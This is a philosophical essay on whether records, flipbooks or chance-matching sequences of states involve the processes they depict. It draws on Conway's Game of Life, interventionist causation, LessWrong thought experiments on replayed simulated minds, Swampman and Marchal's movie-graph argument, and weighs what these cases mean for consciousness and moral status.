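# Flipbooks, recordings and chance matches: when does a sequence of states involve the process it depicts?

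## What it takes for a series of states to be a process

A process such as a pendulum's swing or a computer's calculation passes through a series of states, and a record can preserve every one of them. Film of a pendulum shows each position in the right order, though nothing on the film swings. The difference between process and record matters in the philosophy of mind because some well-known theories hold that a mind is a certain kind of process, and such a process could also leave a complete record, such as a stack of printed frames or a file on a disk. Would the record, or a machine that ran through it, have a mind? Would a random sequence that happened to match the record frame for frame? The answers depend on what makes a series of states a process. They also matter for ethics, since what people owe to a thing depends in part on whether it has experiences.

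### The Game of Life and the blinker

A very small example lets a reader check everything by hand. The Game of Life is a cellular automaton: a grid of cells that all update together, step by step, each according to the condition of the cells near it. The mathematician John Horton Conway devised it, and Martin Gardner made it famous in a 1970 magazine column, which he reprinted in *Wheels, Life, and Other Mathematical Amusements*. Each cell is either live or dead, and its neighbours are the eight cells that touch it along an edge or at a corner. Two rules settle what happens next:

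- A live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours. Otherwise it dies.
- A dead cell becomes live if it has exactly three live neighbours. Otherwise it stays dead.

In Conway's Game of Life, all births and deaths in a step happen at once. Gardner's readers played with counters on a checkerboard, and he passed on Conway's advice to use a second colour for newborn counters, because they don't affect the other births and deaths in the same step.

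In a three-by-three grid, each cell is either live or dead, and everything outside the grid counts as dead. A *state* is a complete list of which cells are live at one moment, so there are 2⁹ = 512 possible states. The *transition rule* *F* fixes the next state from the present one, so if *s* is the state at step *t*, the state at step *t* + 1 is *F*(*s*). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cellular Automata* explains, the rule for a whole automaton comes from a rule for single cells, and each cell responds only to its own neighbourhood.

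Now let the three cells of the middle row be live and the other six dead. The count of live neighbours for each cell gives the next state:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | dead, 2 neighbours: stays dead | dead, 3 neighbours: becomes live | dead, 2 neighbours: stays dead |
| **Middle** | live, 1 neighbour: dies | live, 2 neighbours: survives | live, 1 neighbour: dies |
| **Bottom** | dead, 2 neighbours: stays dead | dead, 3 neighbours: becomes live | dead, 2 neighbours: stays dead |

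The cells directly above and below the centre each touch all three live cells, so both come alive. The two ends of the row touch only the centre and die of isolation. This leaves a live middle column. At the next step the same counts apply with rows and columns exchanged. The cells to the left and right of the centre now have three live neighbours, the ends of the column have one, and the centre still has two, so the row returns. Conway called this pattern a "blinker". The edge of the small grid does not affect it, because no cell outside would ever have more than one live neighbour.

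A *trajectory* is the ordered list of states that a system passes through in one run. The blinker's trajectory is row, column, row, column. The *content* of a sequence is what it depicts or encodes, whatever produced it. The blinker's sequence has the same content in counters, in chalk or on a screen.

A trajectory gives very little information about the rule behind it. The nine-cell grid has 512 possible states, and the blinker visits only two of them. Any rule that turns the row into the column and the column into the row will produce the same run, and there are 512⁵¹⁰ such rules for this grid. One simple example rotates the whole picture by a quarter turn. This rule doesn't count neighbours or apply conditions for birth or death, and it differs from Conway's rules immediately on most other starting patterns, but nobody could tell the two apart by watching the blinker.

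### Causation, dependence and history

When someone plays the game properly, they look at the row, count neighbours and lay out the column. The row brings about the column on this occasion, which is *actual causation*. If the row had been different in the right way, something other than that column would have followed, which is *counterfactual dependence*. The run also has a *causal history*, which is how its states came to exist. An ordinary run has all three, so it is easy to suppose that they are one thing.

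History is the easiest feature to separate from the others. Two boards can differ only in their past: on one, a player has just set out the middle row by hand, while on the other the row arose from a column one step earlier. Both boards are in the same state, follow the same rule and will do the same thing from then on.

Actual causation and dependence are harder to separate, and much of the philosophy of causation since the 1970s has tried to do so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) surveys the work of David Lewis, who began with the idea that a cause makes a difference. He held that one actual event causally depends on another, distinct event if the first would not have occurred without the second. But Lewis saw that causation does not always require this dependence. Suppose two assassins take aim at a dictator. The first fires and kills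 him, and the second holds back on seeing her pull the trigger. The first assassin's shot caused the death, but the death did not depend on it, because the second would have fired if the first had not.

Lewis's remedy was to define a cause as an event joined to its effect by a chain of dependences. The death depends on the bullet in mid-flight, because the partner has already held back by then, and the bullet in mid-flight depends on the first assassin. A later example by Ned Hall shows that this definition fails. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first. Her throw broke the bottle, but the breakage doesn't depend on her rock at any point in its flight, because Billy's rock was on its way throughout. In both stories, the effect doesn't depend on its cause, because an unused back-up would have produced it anyway.

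Philosophers in another tradition look for causation in what connects events rather than in what would have happened otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Processes* describes the main task as distinguishing real processes, such as billiard balls crossing a table, from pseudo-processes, such as moving shadows. Pruss (2007), in *Processes, Marks and Light-Spots*, contrasts a river with the disc of light that a rotating lamp throws on a wall. The disc seems to travel, and if the wall is far enough away it can move faster than light, which no real process can do. Wesley Salmon proposed to tell the two apart by marking them. Dye poured into the river colours the water downstream. A red filter held against the wall turns the disc red at that spot, but the disc turns white again as soon as it moves on, because the lamp produces the disc at each place separately and the disc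 at one place does not help produce the disc at the next.

None of these approaches has won general acceptance. *Metaphysics of Causation*, a Cambridge survey, reviews six families of theory, from laws of nature to mechanisms, and concludes that none completely reduces causation to something else. We can answer the question about records without settling which theory is correct, as long as we say which notion of causation we mean. Someone who says that the frames of a record are "not causally connected" may mean that no frame produced the next, or that the next would have been the same whatever the last had been, and one of these claims can be true while the other is false.

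### The intervention test

We can test whether one state depends on another by changing the first and seeing whether the second changes. The test requires setting the first state directly, because one state can predict another without causing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives the example of a barometer and a storm. Falling air pressure causes both the low reading and the storm, so the reading predicts the storm very well, but forcing the needle down by hand brings no rain. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, uses notation that separates observing a state from setting it. If *X* is the reading and *Y* the storm, observing the reading changes the probability of a storm, so P(*Y* | *X* = *x*) ≠ P(*Y*), but setting the reading does not, so P(*Y* | do(*X* = *x*)) = P(*Y*).

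An intervention in this sense cuts the variable off from its usual causes and leaves everything else working as before. James Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock give four conditions for this, which apply easily to the board. The hand that removes a counter must be the only thing that determines whether that cell is live. It must not also set the next state directly. Whatever moved the hand must not affect the next state by some other route. The remaining causes of the next state, which here include the other eight cells and the player's habit of following the rules, must stay as they were.

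We can apply this to the blinker by removing the centre counter from the live row. The two ends now have no live neighbours and die. The centre and the cells directly above and below it each have two live neighbours, but a birth needs three, so the next state is an empty grid instead of a column. Under the rotation rule, the same intervention gives a column with a gap in the middle. The two systems were indistinguishable while left alone, but they respond differently to the intervention because they differ in *causal structure*, the pattern of which parts affect which others, including what the parts would do in states that do not occur.

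Finding one change that makes no difference to the next state proves little. Consider another pattern, the "block", a two-by-two square of live cells, which never changes because each cell has three live neighbours. If a tester removes one cell, the other three survive because each has two live neighbours, and the gap fills because it has exactly three. The next state is the full block, as it would have been without the change, and a tester who stopped there would conclude that the next state did not depend on the present one. But if the tester removes two cells instead, the grid is empty one step later. The tester therefore needs to try a range of changes and look for a corresponding range of results. Lewis's last theory of causation uses a similar idea. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, it replaced simple dependence with "influence", a pattern in which varying when and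 how the cause occurs varies whether, when and how the effect does.

A more basic limit is that the test detects only dependence. The bottle would still have broken if Suzy had not thrown, even though her throw broke it. Interfering with the row on the board, however much we do it, also cannot show whether a player's hand or an earlier column put it there.

### Minds as computations

A grid with 512 states, such as the blinker's, must repeat itself within 512 steps, which is too few for much thinking. On a large enough grid, Life can compute anything a universal Turing machine can, and so anything an ordinary computer can, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The proof shows how to build the parts of a computer out of Life patterns: memory, logic gates, and wires with a clock to time the signals. Paul Rendell later built a Turing machine in Life.

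Whether a mind could also run there depends on what minds are. *Computational functionalism* is the view that carrying out the right computation is sufficient for consciousness in any material, including silicon or counters on a very large checkerboard. Pruss (2024) imagines a world of particles that obey Life-like rules, but in which each generation gives rise to the next along a line in space, all in a single instant. He argues that if a computational theory of mind is correct, a whole conscious life could take place there in one instant of that world's time, and whoever lived it would still experience its events as coming before and after one another. The states would be ordered by how they produce one another, not by the passage of time.

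A functionalist therefore needs to know what counts as carrying out a computation, especially when a computation has been recorded. *Some thought experiments on digital consciousness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, supposes that a computer runs a human mind and its surroundings as a huge cellular automaton and stores every frame. The computer then loads the frames from disk into memory one after another, instead of calculating each from the last. The memory passes through exactly the same states for the same lengths of time. The post tentatively favours the view that the replayed mind is conscious, because the progression of states is identical, but says it is unclear whether computing the transitions matters.

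The usual definition of computation suggests that a process requires more than a series of states. Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2025), in *Does neural computation feel like something?*, describe a computation as a process in which inputs trigger changes of state according to a set of rules and so lead to an output. They add that, for functionalists, the transitions are as much a part of the mind's organization as the states are. A list of states leaves out the rules, and many different rules can fit the same list, as in the blinker example. This is a good reason to doubt that matching states are enough, but it doesn't settle what else is needed. It may be enough that each state actually produces the next, or the system may also have to be one that would have gone on differently from a different state. Most attempts to define formally when a physical system implements a computation include this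 second requirement. Gidon and colleagues, who are critics of functionalism, base their argument on the difference between the two requirements.

We should first ask, then, whether any given record or chance sequence involves the process whose states it shows. If it does not, we can still ask whether the absence of that process matters morally.

A being has *moral status* if it matters morally for its own sake, so that others can wrong or harm it. Many people think that a capacity for conscious experience is enough for moral status, and on that view it would be terrible to play a record that really involved a mind in pain. But a negative answer to the first question does not by itself settle the second. A diary has no moral status, yet reading it can still wrong the person who wrote it. Not every genuine process matters morally, either. The blinker is a genuine process, but sweeping the counters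 off the board does not harm it. We could attribute consciousness where there is none or miss it where it exists, and people weigh these mistakes differently. Gidon and colleagues, writing about present-day AI, think the danger is crediting machines with a consciousness they lack, at the expense of human beings. Someone less sure than they are that computation cannot suffice for experience will worry more about the opposite mistake.

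## A flipbook of printed frames

A player can run the blinker on a board, print each state on a separate page, and bind the pages in order to make a flipbook. The odd pages show the live row and the even pages show the live column, so anyone who flicks through them sees the same pattern that appeared on the board. The book has the same content as the run, and the intervention test can show whether it also has the same causal structure.

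### Erasing a cell on page one

Suppose a tester erases the centre cell on page one. On the board, the same change would leave the grid empty at the next step, but page two of the flipbook still shows the column.

As the block showed, a single change without effect proves little, so the tester should try others. There are 512 ways to fill in the nine cells on page one, and page two shows the column whichever one is used. In Pearl's notation, with *X* for page one and *Y* for page two, P(*Y* = column | do(*X* = *s*)) = 1 for all 512 states *s*. Page two therefore does not depend on page one, whereas on the board the next state depends on the current one.

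Causation can occur without dependence, as in the case of Suzy's rock. Her rock flew through the air and hit the glass, and the dependence was missing only because Billy's rock was on its way too. In the flipbook, nothing travels from page one to page two, and no back-up would supply the column if page one failed to. The book also fails Salmon's test for real processes, because a smudge on page one stays on page one, much as the red colour stays at the filter when the disc of light moves on. The printed frames therefore lack actual causation as well as counterfactual dependence.

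Even so, page two can be predicted perfectly from page one, because the row on the board produced the column on the board and the printer copied both. The two pages are related through a common source, as a barometer reading and a storm are. If someone had removed the centre counter from the board before the printing began, page one would show a row with a gap and every later page would show an empty grid. The real dependence was therefore between states of the board, and it ended when the run did.

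The binding also connects the pages, but it would hold any pages in any order. If someone took the book that begins with the gapped row and continues with empty grids, and rebound it back to front, it would flip just as smoothly. But live cells would then appear on an empty grid, which Conway's rules forbid.

The reader's thumb does have an effect, since page two would stay hidden if the thumb stopped. But it turns the pages in the same way whatever is printed on them, even a cartoon horse. The thumb only moves the reader from page *n* to page *n* + 1, while Conway's rule determines the next pattern of live cells, *F*(*s*), from the current pattern, *s*.

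### From a running program to scattered frames

The same test applies when the frames show a mind instead of a blinker. The simulated mind in *Some thought experiments on digital consciousness* runs on a three-dimensional grid with no input or output. Each frame is a three-dimensional array of numbers, so a complete record is a four-dimensional array, which the author calls a "mind-trajectory". The author considers four things a computer's owner might do with such frames and reports an intuition about each.

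The computer might calculate each frame from the one before, perhaps 10,000 times a second. If the simulation runs more slowly than a living brain, the simulated mind will not notice, because its surroundings slow down with it. The author thinks a functionalist should call this mind conscious, and suspects many people would agree. At this stage, altering a cell in the computer's memory would still change the next frame it calculates.

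The author still leans towards attributing consciousness when the states are played back from the disk, but less comfortably, because a live simulation would normally process information as it ran. Playback no longer uses the transition rule. The computer only advances the frames, as a reader's thumb does with a flipbook. If someone alters the memory while it holds frame 500, frame 501 still arrives from the disk unchanged.

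The owner could also just leave the frames on the disk. The author can find no good reason why this should make a difference, since a disk and a memory chip both hold binary data and neither has a special power to bring data to life. The author's intuition fails here, though with an effort of imagination the author can accept that somebody might be living on the disk, with the passage of time laid out as a direction in space. At this stage the frames no longer follow one another in time, but all exist together.

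Finally, the owner puts each frame on its own drive and moves the drives to different countries or even different galaxies. The author finds it hard to believe that the frames would still make up a conscious mind, because the pieces of data would no longer have any relation to one another. Scattering them has removed even the physical arrangement that marked them as one series. But the frames were already separate, so it is hard to see why more distance should matter. Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, which inspired the scenarios, explores the idea that such scattered data could still make up a mind.

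The author's intuition fails when the frames stop moving through memory, but the frames stopped depending on one another a step earlier, when the computer stopped calculating. Perhaps the intuition responds to visible activity, since constantly changing memory looks more alive than a disk at rest, but a line drawn there is hard to defend. Pruss imagines a world in which a whole series of Life generations produce one another in a single instant, which suggests that a computational theory of mind does not need the states to follow one another in time. The states must still produce one another, and neither the replayed frames nor the stored ones do that.

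The point about memory and disks is therefore a good one, but it can lead to opposite conclusions. Someone who is sure that the replayed mind is conscious has a reason to accept that the disk is conscious too, but anyone who cannot believe in a conscious disk has an equally good reason to doubt that the replayed mind is conscious.

### The case for a conscious record

The simplest argument that a replayed mind is conscious is that the computer's memory goes through the same states as in the original simulation. *Mathematical consciousness*, a blog post, reaches that conclusion in two steps. It first imagines a computer that simulates ten minutes of its author's brain activity. If the computer takes twenty minutes to compute the same numbers, the post argues, the simulated man still experiences ten, because he has no outside clock to compare with. The post then replaces the simulation with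 a "dumb program" that reads the numbers off a disk in sequence. It considers the two systems functionally identical, and adds that the system can't detect whether its numbers came from the processor or the disk.

Slowing the simulation down leaves the transition rule in place, whereas reading from the disk removes it, so the first step gives little support to the second. The two systems are functionally identical only if "function" means what the memory holds on this one occasion, because they differ in what they would do if anything were different. The simulated man's inability to notice the switch doesn't help the argument much either. Suppose that one frame shows him wondering where his next thought will come from. The playback program loads that frame and then the next because they are stored in that order. If the replay is conscious, it presumably feels just like the original, but if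 it isn't, there is nobody to notice the switch, so the lack of noticing doesn't show whether the replay is conscious.

*Some thought experiments on digital consciousness* points out that a digital simulation is already a series of separate frames, with a short interval between each frame and the next even when the computer calculates them all. This raises the question of why it should matter whether the computer spends that interval calculating or loading. Chess by post suggests an answer, because each move is a reply to the one before even if the players wait weeks between moves. A printed list of the same moves has no gaps, but no move on the list is a reply to anything. In a running simulation, the computer uses the interval to read the old frame and work out the new one.

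A better argument appeals to the simplicity of the rules. Counting neighbouring cells has little in common with how a brain works, and the author finds it odd that consciousness should require this part of the simulation. On this view, the relevant processing happens among the large patterns in the grid, such as those that represent neurons. But the author also says that the simple rules underlie those patterns. A simulated neuron can affect its neighbour only because its cells affect other cells. If a tester deletes the neuron from one frame of a running simulation, the neurons that needed its signal to fire stay silent. In playback, they fire on schedule despite the deletion, because removing the dependence between cells also removes the dependence between neurons.

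The author can also reply that if the calculation matters, we could record it too. We could store the state of every transistor in the computer while it worked out the frames, and play this larger record back on a larger machine. The record would then show the calculation as well as its results, but only in the way that the first record showed the neurons. Changing a transistor's state in one frame of the playback would not change any transistor in the next, because adding detail to a record does not make one frame produce another.

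Readers argued about a record of this kind in response to another LessWrong post, *The conscious tape*, which LessWrong Wiki's *2010 Articles* credits to PhilGoetz. One commenter at first found it absurd that a computation's output could be conscious, then realized he had been picturing too small an output, such as a chess computer's single move. He called the tape that holds this final result Tape A. A second machine could write the whole history of the computation on Tape B, which he thought rich enough to be conscious.

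In support of Tape B, the commenter argued that finding a particular thought on the tape would take the same key as finding it in the working machine. The tape and the machine's activity match part for part, so their sequences of states have the same mathematical structure. But the match doesn't extend to everything the machine could have done, since Tape B holds only one run and the machine would have produced a different run from a different start. Also, finding a thought in a record with a key shows only that the record depicts the thought. We can find a queen's sacrifice in a printed list of chess moves, for example, without one taking place on the paper.

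### A trace is not the program

Another reader made the natural objection to Tape B. Programmers often have a program log each step in a "debug trace" to help them find faults. This reader said that a history of consciousness is not consciousness, just as the trace is not the program.

The objector then conceded that if another machine, Machine C, replayed Tape B, it would reproduce the original consciousness. The writer who proposed the four scenarios felt drawn to the same distinction between moving and resting frames. But the objection to the tape seems to apply to Machine C too. If a trace of the original program is not that program, then a machine that replays the trace isn't running that program either. Machine C does run a program, and its steps depend on one another, since it has to finish with one stretch of tape before it moves on to the next. But its program only fetches whatever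 comes next, and the same program would replay a film or a shopping list.

*Waterfall ethics*, another LessWrong discussion, contains the example closest to the printed flipbook. In the opening post, the poster imagines simulating a person on a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. In the comments, the poster imagines having run the simulation once and printed every configuration of the tape on its own page of a very long book. Does flipping through the book perform the computation again?

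The poster was replying to a participant who had called computation a process, not a state or an arrangement of matter. The participant allowed that it might be a series of states, but said the states must be "causally connected in a specific way". By that definition, which fits the erased-cell test well, flipping through the book computes nothing. Someone else in the discussion pointed out that a tape doesn't settle which computation is meant, since a different machine would do something different with it. The blog post *Does a Simulation Really Need to Be Run?* likewise describes simulation as repeatedly applying rules to a model's state. Its author thinks that explicitly running the rules on every element at every step is clearly enough to bring a simulated mind to life, if the model contains one. But that claim is only that running the rules is sufficient, not that it is necessary, so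 someone who thinks a record is conscious could accept it.

The poster in *Waterfall ethics* denied that flipping through the book would create an experience. In the poster's view, the simulated person's experiences are a fixed consequence of the initial state, and flipping the pages no more creates them than saying that two plus two is four creates the number four. But on this view, running the machine doesn't create them either, and only lets us find out what follows from the initial state. The view therefore gives no grounds for distinguishing the flipbook from the running program.

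The poster supported this with an argument about checking. If you received the book from a stranger, you could only be sure its pages were correct by working out each one from the page before, which would repeat the computation. If running the computation makes someone suffer, then checking the book must too. The poster thought it absurd that a person's suffering should depend on whether somebody had verified a list.

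The important difference between a checker and a reader who flips the pages is what they do with the book, not what they know. If the centre cell is missing from page one, the checker works out that the next grid should be empty and sees that page two is wrong, while the reader just sees the column printed there. The checker's calculation depends on page one, even though the printed page two does not. It is less clear that the checker carries out the whole run, because a checker who starts again from each printed page does many separate one-step calculations and never uses the result of one in the next.

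The simulated person in that discussion is being tortured, which is common in LessWrong's thought experiments. In July 2010 a member called PlaidX started a mock thread to collect "Contrived infinite-torture scenarios", according to the list on the LessWrong Wiki. A reader in the forum's discussion of torture simulated with flipbooks sympathized with PlaidX's complaint. The reader said that people who want to know whether a flipbook could be conscious should ask that, because the torture is irrelevant. A flipbook of a pleasant afternoon would raise the same question. A defender of the example answered that "conscious" is a poorly defined word, and that asking whether a simulation matters morally at least gives us a decision to make. But someone else observed that most people would base that decision on whether they thought the simulation was conscious, so it would still depend on the poorly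 defined word.

### Consciousness as output or as computing

Both sides of the argument about Tape B were responding to a dilemma in *The conscious tape*. PhilGoetz had been reading the philosopher William Rapaport, who holds that cognition is *computable* (some algorithm can produce it) but does not claim that it *is* computation. PhilGoetz, who considers himself a computationalist, noticed that his own account of consciousness had been switching between these two ideas, and that he could not make either work alone.

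Suppose first that consciousness is the output of a computation. Then the algorithm and the machine that produce the output make no difference. A static record can hold the same information as an output spread over time, so if the output is conscious, a tape of it in a drawer is conscious too. Someone could object that the output stops being conscious when it becomes static. PhilGoetz doubts that this is a bigger change than moving a mind from neurons to Tinkertoys (a children's construction set), which computationalists already believe would lose nothing as long as the information stayed the same.

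Now suppose that consciousness is the act of computing. This fits better with the feeling that it matters how a machine reaches its results. But PhilGoetz thinks it abandons computationalism, because a computational analysis considers only outputs and internal states. If two algorithms give the same answers, such an analysis would never show that one of them also produces consciousness as a by-product. He also considers analyses that do look at the act itself. One could count the bits an algorithm erases, but it is hard to believe that consciousness is a pattern of waste heat. One could identify the algorithm's complexity class, but an algorithm is either in a class or not, while consciousness seems to come in degrees. One could measure the running time, but he doubts that anything becomes conscious by taking longer.

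Many readers chose the act of computing as the obvious answer, and PhilGoetz complained that they did so without dealing with his objections to it. One of those objections can be answered, because a computationalist can consider more than outputs and states. A program is a set of instructions for getting from one state to another, and computer scientists routinely distinguish programs that give the same answers. One sorting method may compare every pair of names on a list while another keeps dividing the list in half, and this difference has nothing to do with heat or the make of the computer. Gidon and colleagues describe functionalists as counting the transitions between states as part of a mind's organization. On that view, having the right organization would be the same as having the mind, so consciousness would not be a by-product of the computing. The Tinkertoy comparison also fails,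 because the parts of a Tinkertoy brain would still depend on one another, unlike those of a tape.

The other objection still stands. Once the way of computing matters, somebody has to say which differences between processes affect consciousness. One commenter on *The conscious tape* doubted that any neat procedure could sort conscious computations from the rest, because we understand the word "conscious" through our own case and would have to learn from neuroscience which processes matter. PhilGoetz himself thought the most promising idea was that a tape needs someone to interpret it, whereas a conscious machine might observe itself and supply its own meaning. He did not know how any process could do this, but he was sure a static record could not.

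### Einstein's brain in a book

Being printed on paper does not stop a book from being used to carry out a process. A commenter on *Waterfall ethics* recommends Douglas Hofstadter's dialogue "A Conversation with Einstein's Brain", in which Achilles and the Tortoise discuss a book with a page for each neuron in Einstein's brain. The numbers on each page give that neuron's connections and the conditions under which it fires. To speak to the book, a reader looks up which neurons the sounds would set off in Einstein's ear, then follows the numbers from page to page to work out which neurons fire next. Eventually the calculation reaches the neurons that would have moved his mouth, and the reader can spell out a reply. The reader also changes some of the numbers along the way, so later answers can reflect earlier parts of the conversation.

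If a tester alters a number in this book, the firing of other neurons changes and the reply may change too. Asking a question is also an intervention, since a different question leads to a different answer. A flipbook of Einstein in conversation would show him answering the questions he was asked during the recording, whatever its current owner said to him. The mind in the four scenarios has no input, so nobody could question it, but a tester could still alter one of its cells and check whether the next frame changes.

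The book of Einstein's brain does nothing on its own, and the reader supplies the transition rule, so one might conclude that the only mind involved is the reader's. *Consciousness of simulations and uploads*, a LessWrong discussion about simulating a mind with pencil and paper, includes a reply to this. When we picture a clerk at a desk with a few scraps of paper, we can't see where a second mind would be. But a simulation of a whole brain would be so large that the clerk would live through billions of years for every simulated nanosecond. If we sped it up enough to talk with the simulated person, the clerk would be invisible, and would seem no more conscious to us than an electron obeying the laws of physics. This explains why picturing the clerk is an unreliable way to judge whether there is a second mind, but it doesn't prove that there is one. Speeding up a flipbook, by contrast, would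 only make the picture smoother, and the Einstein in it would still not answer a new question.

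## A random sequence that matches by chance

The pages of a flipbook agree with Conway's rules because a printer copied them from a board where somebody was applying the rules. Frames can also agree with the rules by accident. If a player fills in each three-by-three frame by tossing a fair coin for each cell, without looking at the previous frame, a live column will occasionally follow a live row, as it does in a real blinker. Kory Heath raised this possibility in reply to Bruno Marchal's *MGA 1* (2008), a post to an internet discussion group called the Everything List. Heath pointed out that a random-number generator could in principle produce a whole grid of changing cells that seemed to follow Conway's rules, and he thought that theories of mind have to deal with such cases however unlikely they are.

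### How often the frames match

The coins make all 512 states equally likely. Whatever the present frame *s* may be, Conway's rules allow exactly one successor, *F*(*s*), so the next frame obeys them with a chance of 1 in 512. The tosses for different frames are independent, so we multiply the chances to find how often several transitions in a row will obey:

| Transitions in a row that obey the rule | Chance at any given point | Average number in a million frames |
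|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 512 | about 1,950 |
| 2 | 1 in 262,144 | about 4 |
| 3 | 1 in 134,217,728 | less than 0.01 |

For a grid of *N* cells and a run of *k* transitions, the chance is (2^(−*N*))^*k* = 2^(−*kN*). This formula allows the run to start from any frame. To match a particular record, the first frame has to be right as well, which makes the chance 2^(−(*k*+1)*N*). Three frames that show row, column, row therefore turn up about once in 134 million attempts, although three frames that obey the rule from some starting point or other turn up once in 262,144. The numbers soon become absurd. On a grid of 100 by 100 cells, which is small for Life, the chance of ten lawful transitions is 1 in 2^100,000, a number with more than 30,000 digits. (All this assumes that frames must match cell for cell. An observer who may decide afterwards what each frame stands for will find matches far more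 easily, which is a separate problem.)

Earlier matches don't make another match more likely. However many lawful transitions have occurred, the next random frame still obeys the rule only one time in 512, whereas a careful player's next frame always does. For someone who sees only the frames, each lawful transition therefore multiplies the odds in favour of a real run by 512. On a grid of *N* cells, *k* lawful transitions multiply them by 2^(*kN*). Brent Meeker, another member of the Everything List, made much the same point about a robot whose movements come from a random-number generator. Watching it for a while can give strong evidence that its behaviour is no accident, but cannot completely rule out an accident.

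### Coins and flipbooks

Suppose the coins have just produced the live row, and a tester erases its centre cell before the player tosses for the next frame. This doesn't affect the tosses, so if the coins were going to produce a column, they still will, even though Conway's rules now require an empty grid. In Pearl's notation, with *X* for one frame and *Y* for the next, P(*Y* = *F*(*s*) | do(*X* = *s*)) is 1/512 for every state *s*, whereas on the board it is 1. Each frame comes from its own nine tosses, so no frame helps to produce the next. Like the flipbook, the chance match therefore lacks both actual causation and counterfactual dependence between frames.

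The random sequence also lacks the common source that the flipbook's pages share, so you can't even predict one frame of coin tosses from the frame before it. If someone tossed coins for long enough, cut out a stretch that went row, column, row, column, and bound it, the result would look the same as the printed flipbook. But the flipbook is a record of a blinker, while the bound coin tosses only resemble one, as a cloud can resemble a camel without being a picture of a camel.

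To find the stretch that matches by chance, someone must apply Conway's rules to each frame and compare the result with the next frame, like the person in *Waterfall ethics* who checks a stranger's book page by page. The search involves real calculation, but the frames were generated before it began.

Jesse Mazer, in an exchange with Bruno Marchal (2009), proposed a definition of causal structure that avoids claims about what would have happened otherwise. He suggested listing the facts about a system's actual history, such as "cell 156 is black at step 36", and asking which of them follow from which others, given the laws that govern the system. This definition correctly excludes the lucky stretch. We can deduce each frame from the one before by applying Conway's rules, but those rules don't govern coins, and without them nothing follows from the row. To apply the definition, we must already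 know which laws are at work, and we can't learn that from the frames alone.

### Accidental beginnings

A player could toss the nine coins once, happen to get the live row, and then play by the rules. The opening position arose by chance, but each later state comes from the one before, so this is an ordinary blinker. We need to distinguish *chance origin*, where an accident sets up a system that then runs normally, from *chance succession*, where a fresh accident supplies every state. A chance origin requires only one match, with probability 2^(−*N*) for a particular starting frame, however long the run continues, whereas chance succession requires another equally improbable match at every step.

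The best-known example of chance origin comes from the American philosopher Donald Davidson's 1987 paper "Knowing One's Own Mind". In it, lightning strikes a swamp and destroys Davidson, and at the same moment, by pure coincidence, it turns other matter there into an exact physical replica of him, which he called Swampman. Swampman walks out of the swamp, goes home, and seems to recognize Davidson's friends. Davidson denied that it really recognizes them, since it has never met them before, or that it means anything by the word "house", since it never learned the word. *Davidson's externalism and Swampman's troublesome biography* describes the view behind this verdict, that language and thought rest on historical and causal connections with the world. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism and Self-Knowledge*, several theories similarly hold that a concept gets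 its content from certain causal relations to the thing it is about.

Swampman's causal history may therefore affect what his thoughts are about, or whether he has thoughts at all, but not whether a process is going on in his head. If a tester blocks a nerve in his arm while he seems to be feeling for his keys, his hand will stop moving. The same would have happened to Davidson, so the intervention test gives the same result for both. Someone can agree with Davidson about the word "house" and still think that Swampman would be in pain if he broke a leg. Anyone who explains pain itself by a history of contact with the world must deny that he would be, but because of his past and not because of any fault in how his neurons affect one another.

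A Boltzmann brain has even less of a past than Swampman, who at least resembles someone who existed. It is named after Ludwig Boltzmann, the nineteenth-century physicist who explained heat through the statistics of molecules. If matter moves about at random for long enough, it should occasionally fall into almost any arrangement, including a working brain with apparent memories of a life that nobody lived. Cosmologists mostly treat such brains as a warning sign about a theory of the universe. If the theory predicts far more of them than ordinary observers, people who believe it have reason to distrust their own memories, including those of the evidence for it. The example also shows that a process can begin without any earlier process to copy, since the brain's neurons make one another fire for as long as it holds together.

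How long the brain holds together matters. If it lasts a second, it can perhaps have a second's worth of thought. If it falls apart at once, and another accident elsewhere happens to produce the state that would have come next, the first state did nothing to bring about the second, as with two lucky frames of coin tosses.

### Marchal's movie-graph argument

Bruno Marchal, a Belgian logician, has used chance succession in an argument about the mind that he first presented in Toulouse in 1988 and set out again in three posts to the Everything List in November 2008. He assumes two views that many people accept together and tries to derive an absurdity from the combination. *Mechanism*, in his sense, is the view that a person could survive with an artificial brain if it did the right computations, which is roughly computational functionalism. The *physical supervenience thesis* says that consciousness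 depends on the physical activity of the brain, so consciousness cannot differ unless that activity differs.

Marchal's argument begins with Alice, who has had an artificial brain made of logic gates since a tumour destroyed her own in early childhood. At 3.17 p.m., during a mathematics exam, one gate breaks and fails to signal the next, but a particle from an ancient cosmic explosion happens to trigger the second gate at the right moment. Another particle then repairs the broken gate. Marchal asks whether this changed Alice's consciousness, and most people will say it did not. He then imagines that 2,440 gates break, and finally that all of them are broken for the whole exam, with a particle happening to replace every missing signal. Alice passes, and afterwards tells her mother that she had thought the problem was easy. Was she a *zombie* during the exam, someone who behaves like a conscious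 person but experiences nothing?

Marchal thinks anyone who accepts his two assumptions must say no. A gate responds to the signal that reaches it and has no information about its source. If Alice lost consciousness because her signals came from the wrong place, he argues, her gates would need a kind of "prescience" about their neighbours.

*MGA 2* (Marchal, 2008) replaces the chance match with a recording. Alice is now asleep and dreaming, so her brain has almost no inputs or outputs. Engineers have rebuilt it as a flat network of optical gates between two sheets of glass, connected by laser beams. When light falls on any connection, a special fluid between the sheets triggers the correct signal along it. A camera films the network during one dream. Later the gates fail, and a projector throws the film onto the network, where its light triggers the missing signals, as the cosmic particles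 did during the exam. Marchal argues that if Alice was conscious during the exam, she must be conscious here too. Yet when every gate has failed, only a film of her brain's activity is left.

In *MGA 3*, Marchal (2008) takes the last step and removes the film. He relies on the principle that if a part makes no difference to some range of activity, we can remove it without affecting that activity. For example, someone who only ever uses 990 of a computer's 1,000 processors can throw the other ten away. If we cut a hole in the screen, the rest of the picture carries on as before, so that piece of screen was not needed, and the same is true of every other piece. A hole in the film also leaves the rest of the picture unchanged, so we can enlarge it until no film remains, and Alice's dream would then depend on the projection of nothing.

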